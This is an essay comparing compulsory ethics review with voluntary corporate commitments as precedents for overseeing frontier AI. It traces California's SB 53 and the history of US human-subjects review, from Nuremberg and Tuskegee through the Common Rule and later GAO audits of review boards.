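# Mandatory Review Boards or Voluntary Commitments: Two Precedents for AI Safety Oversight

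## What separates a voluntary commitment from compulsory review

In the United States, a researcher who wants to test a new drug on people must, with few exceptions, first get permission from an ethics board. A company that promises decent conditions in its suppliers' factories has usually needed nobody's permission, and the main consequence of breaking the promise is bad publicity. Both forms of oversight are decades old. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have mostly followed the second. Since the 2023 White House commitments, they have promised to test their models for dangers before release, and legislators have only recently begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. It is unsettled whether AI safety will come under compulsory review, as experiments on people did, or stay largely a matter of company promises, but the older cases offer some evidence about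 what determines the outcome.

### Frontier AI, and what there is to oversee

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older AI systems typically handled one. The category has no fixed lower limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines it only as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul included any model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold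 for computing power.

A shifting definition of the frontier is awkward for legislators, because a company needs to know before it starts training a model whether a law will cover it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, therefore sets numerical thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

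Few organisations build such models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The best-known American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Oversight could apply at several stages of a model's development and use. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers first train a model on enormous amounts of data, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refine it with further training. The company can then use the model internally, release it to customers, or do both. Training, internal use and release are the three stages that matter most here, and outsiders can see much more of some than of others.

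When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and regulators learn mainly what companies choose to tell them. Yet the internal version can be riskier. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the company has left out the training to refuse harmful ones. A company may also let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

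Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed only when nobody outside the developer can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. The second definition seems better for oversight, because a model that helps to build its successor matters whether or not outsiders can use it. Such internal use is already substantial. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosures that it used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of the model's own development, and that staff who used the preview version reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. A check made only at release may therefore come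 after the model has done some of its most consequential work.

### Two existing models of oversight

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university, hospital or other research institution, that must approve a study on people before it starts. Unlike an advisory committee, it has approval power, meaning a reviewer's authority to stop an activity from starting or continuing. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, published in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, let a board approve a study, require changes or reject it. The board can later suspend a study that departs from its requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The Common Rule, a parallel set of federal regulations with roots in the National Research Act of 1974,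 gives boards the same power to approve studies, require changes or reject them (GPO, *IRB review of research*, 2020).

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what companies promise or do about their effects on society beyond what the law requires. It includes codes of conduct for suppliers, environmental pledges and lists of business that a company will not take on. Most of it consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises whose breach carries no legal penalty of its own. The company decides whether to make the promise, how to word it and when to drop it. Customers, employees and investors may well object, and sometimes the company gives way, but they have no authority to overrule it.

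The idea of applying both models to AI is several years old. James E. Baker, a law professor and former judge, argued in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that existing law leaves large gaps in determining how, and whether, people will use AI ethically. He wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose online summary lists three main tools for filling those gaps: ethical guidelines and professional codes, institutional review boards (IRBs), and corporate social responsibility (CSR).

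Baker says that IRBs, which the paper calls "internal" review boards, are the main procedure for reviewing research ethics at universities, and that this review is compulsory for federally funded research on people. Universities may choose to extend it to other work. Baker asks whether it is time for "a common rule for AI", under which a research team might have to submit a data management plan, a plan for reducing bias, and a statement of who would stay in control of the system. Baker also suggests, in a single sentence, that corporations might consider using IRBs.

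Baker notes that private companies do most AI development, and that corporate social responsibility (CSR) may be the main influence on how they behave where no law applies. Their motives can be patriotism, self-interest, altruism, or pressure from clients and staff. Baker's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon project to detect and track objects in drone footage. Google withdrew from it after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, though no law required it to. Companies have no duty to apply CSR principles, Baker notes, but those that ignore them may attract unwelcome publicity, lawsuits and eventually legislation.

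Baker presents the tools as complements to law but does not ask why one acquired legal force and the other mostly did not. Baker does hint at a reason, writing that voluntary professional codes compete badly with industry's financial incentives and academics' wish to be first. That criticism ought to apply to CSR and to the suggestion about corporate IRBs as well. A board that a company sets up by choice follows the procedure of compulsory review but has the legal footing of a voluntary commitment, because the company can overrule or abolish it.

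### Five questions for every case

The corporate IRB shows that an arrangement's name is a poor guide to how it works, so it is more useful to ask the same five questions about each case: who writes the standard, who checks compliance, whether the checker has approval power, what follows a breach, and what the public sees. The table gives short answers for a drug trial, a clothing company's supplier, and a new AI model from a large developer under California law.

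| | Drug trial | Supplier's factory | New AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Federal regulators | The clothing company | The AI company, on topics that the law lists |
| Who checks? | An IRB and the FDA | An auditor, whom the clothing company or the factory pays | Mostly the AI company itself |
| Approval power? | Yes, before and during the trial | No | No |
| What follows a breach? | The board can halt the trial | A repair plan, or lost orders | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
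| What does the public see? | Little of the review itself | Whatever the clothing company publishes | The company's safety rules and summaries of its tests |

For drug trials, the FDA's regulations set the criteria for review but leave a lot to judgment. A board must find, for instance, that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It decides by majority vote at a meeting that includes at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific, and it must review the study again at least once a year. Drug companies must also submit detailed plans and results to the FDA before and during testing, which gives the agency its own information about the trial. Kwon and Casper contrast this requirement with the thin disclosure rules for AI. Reports of serious problems go to the institution and to the FDA. The public can look up many trials in a registry but rarely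 learns what a board discussed.

One of the criteria limits the comparison with AI. Under the regulations, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board protects the people in the study, but much of the worry about frontier AI concerns people who never agreed to take part.

**The factory.** Suppose a clothing company buys shirts from a factory that it does not own, and has a code of conduct against locked fire exits and unpaid overtime. An auditing firm visits, perhaps once a year, and writes a report. The auditor cannot close the factory. The clothing company can insist on repairs or take its orders elsewhere, and it may hesitate to do either if the shirts are cheap and the season is near. If the code is a term of the purchase contract, the clothing company can enforce it against the factory, while the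 factory's workers normally cannot enforce it against the clothing company. So a single document can be binding for the supplier and voluntary for the company that wrote it. (Local labour law applies in any case, where somebody enforces it.)

**The AI model.** Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. One topic is outside assessors, and the developer need only describe its approach to using them. The developer doesn't need an official's approval to release a model, but before or at release it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments,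 in which it may black out trade secrets and security details.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public has no right to see the summary, and Kwon and Casper add that the state has no independent way to verify it. If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the provision covers, which looks too small to deter a company by itself, though publicity from the lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

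### The ground between voluntary and binding

A rule is binding if a court, regulator, funder or arbitrator can enforce it. The California law is binding by that definition, although it is closer to the factory than to the drug trial in who writes the standard and in the lack of approval power. "Voluntary" and "binding" are better understood as the ends of a scale, with at least three kinds of arrangement between a bare promise and a general duty to get permission.

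- A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report something, without a duty to obtain permission. Much of SB 53 is of this kind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to convert years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce.
- An enforceable contract binds those who sign it, and a court or arbitrator can order them to perform. Governments can use contracts in this way when they buy things, though Baker observes that such terms influence only the companies that want the business.
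- A funding condition is a requirement that binds only those who accept a funder's money. The Common Rule works largely like this. The FDA's regulations, by contrast, apply to drug trials whoever pays for them.

Baker lists other intermediate incentives, including tax credits, insurance prices, and official certificates that a company might want for marketing. Licences and permits are close to binding, because a company cannot enter the market without one.

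The scale is a simplification, since an arrangement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A funding condition may carry full approval power but not cover privately funded work, which is a serious gap in a field where companies pay for most of the work. A disclosure duty can apply to every large developer in a state without stopping any of them from proceeding. SB 53 makes a developer's commitments enforceable but leaves their content to the developer. The developer must follow its framework but can rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

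As of early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Past cases may help show how such a mixture tends to change, but they can only suggest causes. There are few of them, and because their outcomes are known, it is easy to pick out the scandal or statute that seems to have produced each outcome and forget similar scandals that had no such effect. Several conditions also tended to change at once. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and half a dozen cases cover at most six. A condition found in every case of compulsory review and in no voluntary case is worth taking seriously as a possible cause, but it could still be a coincidence or a side effect of something nobody recorded.

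## How review of experiments on people became compulsory in the United States

Compulsory review of experiments on people took almost forty years to build in the United States. It began in 1953 as the internal procedure of one government hospital, and in 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted it as a common rule. The government made prior review a condition of its medical research grants in 1966, six years before a reporter exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972. Tuskegee therefore cannot be the whole explanation for compulsory review, although short accounts often attribute it to scandal, and to Tuskegee above all.

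### Principles without a procedure

Until the middle of the twentieth century, there was little American law on research on people. Courts dealt with the subject in malpractice suits, and the general rule seemed to be that a doctor experimented "at his peril" if the patient came to harm. *Report on Charge III*, by Katz, Brown and colleagues, part of a federal panel's 1973 findings on the Tuskegee study, describes a softer attitude from 1935, when the Supreme Court of Michigan accepted that medicine could not progress without some experiments, so long as the patient agreed and the doctor did not stray too far from accepted methods.

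In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and set out ten principles for experiments on people. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent absolutely essential. Others require that an experiment promise useful results that no other method could provide, and that its risks never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem it is meant to solve.

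The Nuremberg Code had great moral standing but little effect on American practice. It had no legal force, and nobody was responsible for applying it. According to MIT Technology Review, the crimes were also so horrific that ordinary researchers found it hard to believe the principles applied to them. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist and law professor, summed up the profession's view of the Code as "a good ethics code for barbarians". Katz (1996), in *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial*, later argued that the judges had intended it for ordinary medical research as well. *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, by ACHRE, a presidential committee on radiation experiments, describes postwar American studies that used sick patients without their consent and were not meant to treat them.

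Medical associations wrote their own codes, but these sometimes differed, and researchers had no way to find out which to follow. Katz and colleagues compare the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration of 1964 with the American Medical Association's guidelines of 1966. Helsinki gave subjects the right to withdraw at any time, which the American guidelines left out. The American guidelines allowed research on children only where competent adults would not be suitable subjects, a limit missing from Helsinki.

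In the late 1950s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, considered adopting the Nuremberg Code or a similar code. For *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, Frankel (1972) interviewed the officials involved and read their files. One official said the effort failed largely because nobody could devise a single code that suited the whole range of biomedical experiments.

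### Group review at one hospital

NIH had meanwhile tried another approach in its own hospital, the Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, which opened in 1953 to perform nonstandard procedures on people to gain new knowledge. That November, NIH issued rules under which a committee of its own doctors and scientists would review certain studies in advance and advise the director, who made the final decision.

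The committee reviewed every study that used healthy volunteers, most of whom belonged to religious sects and served as a duty of their faith. It reviewed a study on patients only if somebody referred it because it was unusually hazardous or departed from accepted practice. Officials thought it intrusive to come between a doctor and a patient. Katz and colleagues write that no research on people took place at the Center after 1953 without a committee's approval, but Frankel's more detailed account suggests that a good deal of research on patients escaped full review.

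The sociologist Laura Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), traces today's review boards to this committee. She argues that officials set up group review early and for their own purposes, including managing legal risk. If she is right, the basic design existed long before any public outcry.

The Center's rules did not apply to the universities and hospitals that received NIH grants. Panels of scientists judged each proposal's merit but had no required set of ethical principles to apply. After approval, the researcher and the institution were responsible for the work for up to seven years. NIH asked institutions to set up systems for protecting subjects, but few had done so by the 1960s, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

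In an NIH-funded survey in 1962, researchers at Boston University wrote to 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Nine had a document setting out procedures for clinical research, and only two of those documents applied to all such research. Sixteen departments used special consent forms. The true share of departments with procedures or forms was probably lower, since those without them had less reason to reply. The survey is the closest this history comes to a test of voluntary review, and it suggests that most institutions did not set up committees when they had no obligation to.

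### The drug law of 1962

Congress acted first on drugs. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1958, and his cause became more urgent after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required the FDA to judge whether new drugs were effective as well as safe, and required the government to regulate how companies tested drugs on people.

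The amendments also required subjects' consent in tests of experimental drugs. The FDA's regulations allowed exceptions where consent was not feasible, such as when the patient was in a coma, and gave doctors broad discretion to skip it if they judged that asking would harm the patient.

The law did not require review committees. The FDA added that requirement only in 1971, following a model other officials had already developed. But because companies needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, the agency could set conditions for privately funded trials, which NIH could not do.

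### Grants on condition of review

By the early 1960s, James Shannon, the director of NIH, had his own reasons to worry. Medical research and the range of procedures surgeons could attempt were both growing fast. In one case that disturbed him, a university surgeon had transplanted an animal's kidney into a person without consulting anybody at the institution. Shannon thought the operation was unlikely to help the patient or teach anyone anything.

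A study partly funded by the Public Health Service (PHS), NIH's parent agency, then caused a scandal. In 1963, two doctors injected cancer cells into elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. They told the patients to expect something experimental but did not mention cancer. New York's authorities found both doctors guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation. When a related lawsuit reached court, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defence. The PHS refused, and the parties settled.

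Shannon had asked his staff to study the question. Their November 1964 report warned of growing legal and ethical risk but advised NIH against setting standards itself, since any code it wrote would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory" because it implied that what scientists did at universities was no concern of NIH, even when NIH paid for it.

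In September 1965 Shannon took the matter to the National Advisory Health Council, a body of outside advisers. Frankel quotes a participant who feared that the PHS would "look pretty bad" if the Brooklyn case came to court, because it had no procedure for even learning of such a problem. The council adopted a resolution in December, and Surgeon General William Stewart turned it into policy on 8 February 1966. From then on, the PHS would award a grant for research on people only if the institution explained how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the work beforehand. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the investigator would obtain consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

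Stewart soon sent revisions to the heads of institutions in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (1966). In July he extended the policy to all PHS grants for research, training and demonstration projects, and required one assurance from each institution instead of a separate one for each application. Committee members could have no vested interest in the project they were judging. After 1 November the PHS would not consider an application to study people from an institution without an approved assurance. In December Stewart confirmed that the policy applied to the behavioural and social sciences, where some researchers had complained that fully informed consent would ruin studies that depend on deception.

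The Surgeon General needed no new law to impose these requirements because they were conditions of funding, which medical schools badly wanted. In 1970 NIH provided about 53% of federal support for medical research, and just over 30% of its more than 11,000 research grants involved human subjects. By 1973 more than 700 institutions had set up committees to satisfy the government's requirements.

Officials preferred local committees to a national code partly on principle, because NIH had a strong tradition of giving money without conditions, and partly because they thought federal supervision of tens of thousands of grants and contracts was unworkable. Dael Wolfle, a member of the council, recalled that general rules would have been either too vague to use without much interpretation or so specific that they tried to cover every situation. The result was self-regulation in which the government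 required a committee but left most of the substance of review to its members, who were usually colleagues of the people they reviewed.

### Beecher's 22 examples

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard Medical School, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 1966. The paper described 22 experiments, mostly by respected investigators, that he considered unethical or questionable. In one, researchers gave hepatitis to children seeking admission to the Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. The parents had agreed, but they may have feared that the school would turn their children away if they refused. Beecher wrote that many patients in his examples had never received a satisfactory explanation of the risk, and that hundreds more had not known they were in an experiment.

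The article often gets credit for federal regulation. *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*, for instance, calls the rules a direct result of it, but in the same sentence says they began in February 1966, four months before the article appeared. Beecher may still have influenced the policy somewhat. He had published a book on the subject in 1959, and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* describes lectures in which he developed the material before 1966. Frankel thinks the book reminded doctors of the problem, but found that momentum inside the PHS was already strong when the article came out.

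No statute followed. In 1968 the Senate held hearings on Walter Mondale's proposal for a commission on the social and ethical problems of new medicine, and some leading doctors were appalled. The surgeon Owen Wangensteen wrote to Mondale that the matter would subside if Congress left it alone. He added, "Discussion should not be restrained, but legislative action, never."

### Tuskegee

The 1966 policy applied to outside institutions, but the PHS also did its own research. Since 1932 it had been following about 400 poor Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. According to *Evolution of informed consent in research*, the researchers had planned on six months but continued for forty years. They offered the men free examinations, meals and burial insurance, and did not ask for informed consent. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical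 and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* adds that most of the men who attended the clinic believed they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". Penicillin had proved effective by 1945, but the researchers withheld it. Up to 28 men died for lack of treatment, according to Leary in *Behind Closed Doors, Part 1*.

The PHS had extended committee review to its own research in 1967. Unlike the rules for outside institutions, its internal policy did not require further review once a study was under way, and Katz and colleagues blame this omission for the long neglect of Tuskegee. A committee examined the study in 1969, at the investigators' request, and approved its continuation. The only record of the meeting is an unofficial summary, from which the panel could not work out the committee's reasons.

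The study ended because Peter Buxtun, a former PHS employee, leaked the story to the press. Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported it in the *Washington Star* on 25 July 1972, and other newspapers followed the next day.

Two senators introduced bills that year. Jacob Javits proposed writing most of the existing grant requirements into law. Hubert Humphrey complained that "the powerless, the poor, the least educated" were the most likely subjects of experiments. He proposed an independent five-member board that would review all planned, federally funded medical experiments on people and could ask a court to stop those that broke its guidelines. In 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held hearings on human experimentation and also proposed a national board. A House subcommittee held its own hearings that September.

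### The national board that Congress turned down

The most detailed plan came from the Tuskegee panel. Katz and colleagues considered the local committees an important advance and wanted to keep them, but found serious defects. The standards were so vague that each committee had to decide for itself matters such as what balance of risk and benefit was acceptable. Committees did not publish their decisions, so they could not learn from one another. They were also supposed to keep reviewing studies after approval, but they were short of time and often did so carelessly.

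The panel therefore asked Congress for a permanent National Human Investigation Board. The board would write detailed policies, publish important decisions to build up a body of case law, hear appeals from investigators, and set up no-fault insurance for injured subjects. The panel wanted it to be independent of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the PHS's parent department, because HEW conducted and funded research. Humphrey's board would have checked individual experiments, whereas the panel left that to local professionals and wanted fewer outsiders involved. Ideally, the national board would also have authority over private research, but the panel was unsure whether Congress could grant this.

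Congress created no such board. Researchers preferred local review, and many institutions already had a committee. HEW proposed regulations in October 1973 (National Institutes of Health, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1973) and issued them in 1974. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who later directed a presidential commission on medical ethics, describes the department as "scrambling" to show Congress that it could protect subjects without a new law. His account is a reply to the essay by Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf in The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*.

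The compromise was the National Research Act, which passed the Senate by 72 votes to 14 and the House by 311 to 10. President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974. The Act required institutions that applied to HEW for money to study people to have a review committee, which it named an institutional review board. It also created an 11-member national commission that could recommend rules but not enforce them. Early drafts of the Act had made the commission permanent, but the final version gave it less than three years. The Act authorised a permanent advisory council as well, but HEW's leaders decided a few years later that another commission had made the council unnecessary.

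The Act changed little in daily practice for the hundreds of institutions that already had committees, but it meant that a later Surgeon General could not simply withdraw the requirement.

### From one department to a common rule

The temporary commission, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, had to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. It started with seven and reduced them to three in *The Belmont Report* (1978). Respect for persons means honouring people's own choices, chiefly through informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks low and benefits high. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, an obvious question after Tuskegee. Like the Nuremberg Code, the report is a short statement of principles, and it gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. But the commission, unlike the Nuremberg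 judges, was writing for a country where hundreds of boards already had the job of applying such principles.

The health department issued new regulations in 1981 in response to the commission's work, but they did not bind the rest of the government. According to Capron, the 1974 Act applied only to research that HEW conducted or supported, not to all federal research as Rothstein and Wolf describe, and 22 other agencies had varying rules of their own. In December 1981 the President's Commission, which Capron directed, recommended that all of them adopt the health department's core rules and thought that 180 days should be enough to arrange it, but the change took almost ten years. *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), known as the Common Rule, lists 15 departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and Veterans Affairs.

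The Common Rule still covers only research that the federal government conducts or funds, so a study that has no federal funding and doesn't test a product needing FDA approval falls outside both sets of rules. This may be the case when a hospital tries a new surgical technique at its own expense or a company runs psychological experiments on its customers.

Many institutions choose to review research that federal rules do not cover. An early 1970s survey cited by Katz and colleagues found that 85% of committees reviewed all clinical research at their institution regardless of funding. Maryland and Virginia apply the Common Rule's standards to all research, though Rothstein and Wolf report little enforcement. Attempts to close the gap nationally have failed. In 2001 a presidential bioethics commission called for legislation to protect subjects in privately sponsored research and to create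 a single federal oversight office, according to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*. In the most recent revision of the Common Rule, the health department proposed extending it beyond federally funded research, but dropped the idea from the final version in 2017.

### Scandal, legal risk and money

Scandal, the most familiar explanation for compulsory review, fits the statute well but does not explain why NIH began group review in 1953. The National Research Act came less than two years after Heller's article. Kristi Hottenstein, a specialist in higher education, applies the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and willing politicians come together. Tuskegee drew attention to the problem and made politicians willing to act, and review boards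 already existed as a solution. But scandal alone does not explain why other publicised experiments had led to no statute. The Tuskegee panel listed several from the previous decade, including Willowbrook and the whole-body irradiation of cancer patients in Cincinnati.

Stark's account is better on the early years. Frankel's evidence, gathered four decades earlier, supports the part about legal risk. A government lawyer urged the PHS in 1965 to define the limits of its responsibility, and the Brooklyn case clearly frightened people. It is harder to say how much weight to give this evidence. Shannon told the advisory council that keeping the government out of trouble was a minor responsibility and that encouraging sound research was the major one, but he needed the council's support and was unlikely to say the reverse. Scandal and legal risk are also hard to separate because the Brooklyn case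 involved both.

The government's control of grants and drug approval best explains where review became compulsory. The rules apply almost entirely to research that receives federal money or needs FDA approval, even though private research can injure people in the same ways, and proposals to extend them failed in 1973, 2001 and 2017. This control explains the timing less well, because NIH had been giving grants for many years before 1966 without using them to require review. Most plausibly, control over grants made it easy to require review, fear of another scandal like the one in Brooklyn gave officials a reason to do so, and the outcry over Tuskegee led Congress to write their policy into law.

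Beecher reported 22 experiments and Heller only one, yet only her report led to a statute, partly because their audiences differed. Beecher wrote for doctors in a medical journal, and in 1959 he had argued that most rules for human experimentation would probably do more harm than good. Heller's story told the general public about an experiment whose victims were poor Black men, deceived for decades by their own government. Timing mattered too. In 1966 the PHS had just introduced a policy, and Congress could reasonably wait to see whether it worked. By 1972 most large institutions had committees, so a law requiring them would place little extra burden on researchers.

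Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. The 1969 review may have mattered a great deal, because it showed that officials running the existing system could still let a study like Tuskegee continue. It was also an awkward precedent for the remedy Congress chose, because it was a review committee that had let Tuskegee go on.

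## What ethics boards do, and how well they protect people

The 1969 committee on Tuskegee left no official record, but a board today must keep minutes, follow written procedures, and find that a study meets federal criteria before approving it. An inspector can therefore check whether a board followed the rules. It is much harder to tell whether following them protects anyone, and half a century after the National Research Act there is still little evidence.

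### One study's path through a board

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital has a federal grant to test a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. Before enrolling anyone, she sends the board her protocol (the detailed study plan), the consent form, and any recruitment advertisements.

The board's office first works out how much review the study needs. Some low-risk research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt, though federal guidance says the investigator should not make that decision. Other studies qualify for expedited review if their type is on a federal list and they pose only minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the process. One experienced member can handle an expedited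 review. That member may approve the study or ask for changes, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) only the full board can reject it.

A trial of a new drug goes to the full board. Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. GAO notes that the outside member does not have to be present for a vote, so a meeting made up entirely of hospital staff can approve the hospital's own study, provided that one of them is a nonscientist.

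To approve the trial, the board must find that it meets every criterion in section 46.111, which eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* sets out. For an ordinary study there are seven:

1. The design keeps risks to participants to a minimum, where possible by using tests that the patients would have anyway.
2. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
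3. The selection of participants is equitable.
4. The investigator will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.
5. The investigator will document that consent.
6. Where appropriate, somebody will monitor the data to keep participants safe.
7. Where appropriate, the study protects privacy and confidentiality.

Children, prisoners and other participants vulnerable to coercion or undue influence need additional safeguards. The second criterion leaves the most to judgment because the regulations give no method for weighing, for example, a patient's risk of fainting against the value of a better drug.

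The board will probably ask for changes, perhaps a simpler consent form or an extra blood test to catch kidney damage early. If it rejects the trial, it must give its reasons in writing and let the doctor respond, but she has no right to appeal to an outside body. If it approves the trial, she can start enrolling patients. From then on, she must report unexpected problems and get the board's agreement before changing the protocol. The board reviews the trial every year and can still suspend it.

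Boards learn most of what they know about a study in progress from the people running it. Ten of the 11 boards that GAO questioned visited research sites, or asked their institution to, if there was a complaint or other cause for concern. Only six made routine visits, and four of those did not make them when reviewing research at another institution.

### Two deaths and a suspension

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He died four days after receiving the treatment, from an inflammatory reaction that shut down his kidneys, liver and lungs. The National Memo's *RFK Jr. Rips Away Protection Of Human Subjects In Medical Trials* reports that the lead researcher had an ownership stake in the company sponsoring the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported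 serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form omitted the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. A board had reviewed the trial, but boards can only weigh the risks they are told about. The Senate held hearings, and legislators promised sweeping reforms of the boards.

The board could have found the danger itself in the case of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at a Johns Hopkins asthma centre. In 2001 she volunteered for a study there of how the airways stay open. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug not approved for inhalation, and died of lung failure about a month later. The investigator had missed articles from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage, and the board did not ask for more evidence that inhaling it was safe. The investigator had also continued the study without first telling the board that an earlier volunteer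 had developed a cough.

Enforcement was the job of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that oversees boards under the Common Rule. On 19 July 2001, OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, which then received more federal medical research money than any other university. The office had found that Hopkins's boards did not discuss most new studies individually at their meetings. Hopkins called the suspension unwarranted but agreed to a corrective plan, and research began to resume within days.

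The penalty was crude because nearly all of the more than 2,000 studies it affected had nothing to do with Roche's death. But it also gave every university with federal grants a reason to take review seriously. Black's *Research and Human Subjects* lists earlier suspensions at other institutions, including Duke University Medical Center and the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

### Boards that work for a fee

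Universities and hospitals run most boards, but a growing share of drug research goes to independent boards, which are not part of any institution that conducts or sponsors research. Most of their reviews are commercial. The researcher or sponsor pays a fee and can often choose the board.

In 2009 GAO investigators tested the arrangement by inventing a medical device, a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation to prevent scar tissue. They sent the protocol to three independent boards. Two rejected it, and Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved it. Coast then agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies, and later closed. The investigators also made up a review board and registered it with HHS, whose officials replied that they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile. Three boards are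 too few to estimate how often such a protocol would be approved. But a sponsor needs only one approval, and the investigators encountered nothing that would have stopped a real company from trying boards until one approved its protocol.

GAO calculated that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of all boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the later figure by slowing work at universities. Two companies with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data.

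Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed might make commercial boards less attentive to harm. Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) blamed private equity for worsening both conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. University boards also have conflicts, because their institutions want the grants. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, in which 25% of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study it affected. Commercial boards may also have better-trained staff, and some bar their sales teams from attending meetings. Nobody has shown that either kind of board protects participants better.

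### The federal office since 2023

GAO found that the government inspected few boards of any kind. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year and visited about 13% of the organisations that run boards. OHRP completed 88 inspections in those 12 years, covering about 5% of the boards it oversees, and none in 2021. OHRP's inspections are more thorough than the FDA's, with teams of eight to ten people reading the records of 30 to 50 studies, but most boards could expect never to have one. Carome (2017), of the consumer group Public Citizen, had already complained in *Outrage of the Month* that enforcement had plummeted.

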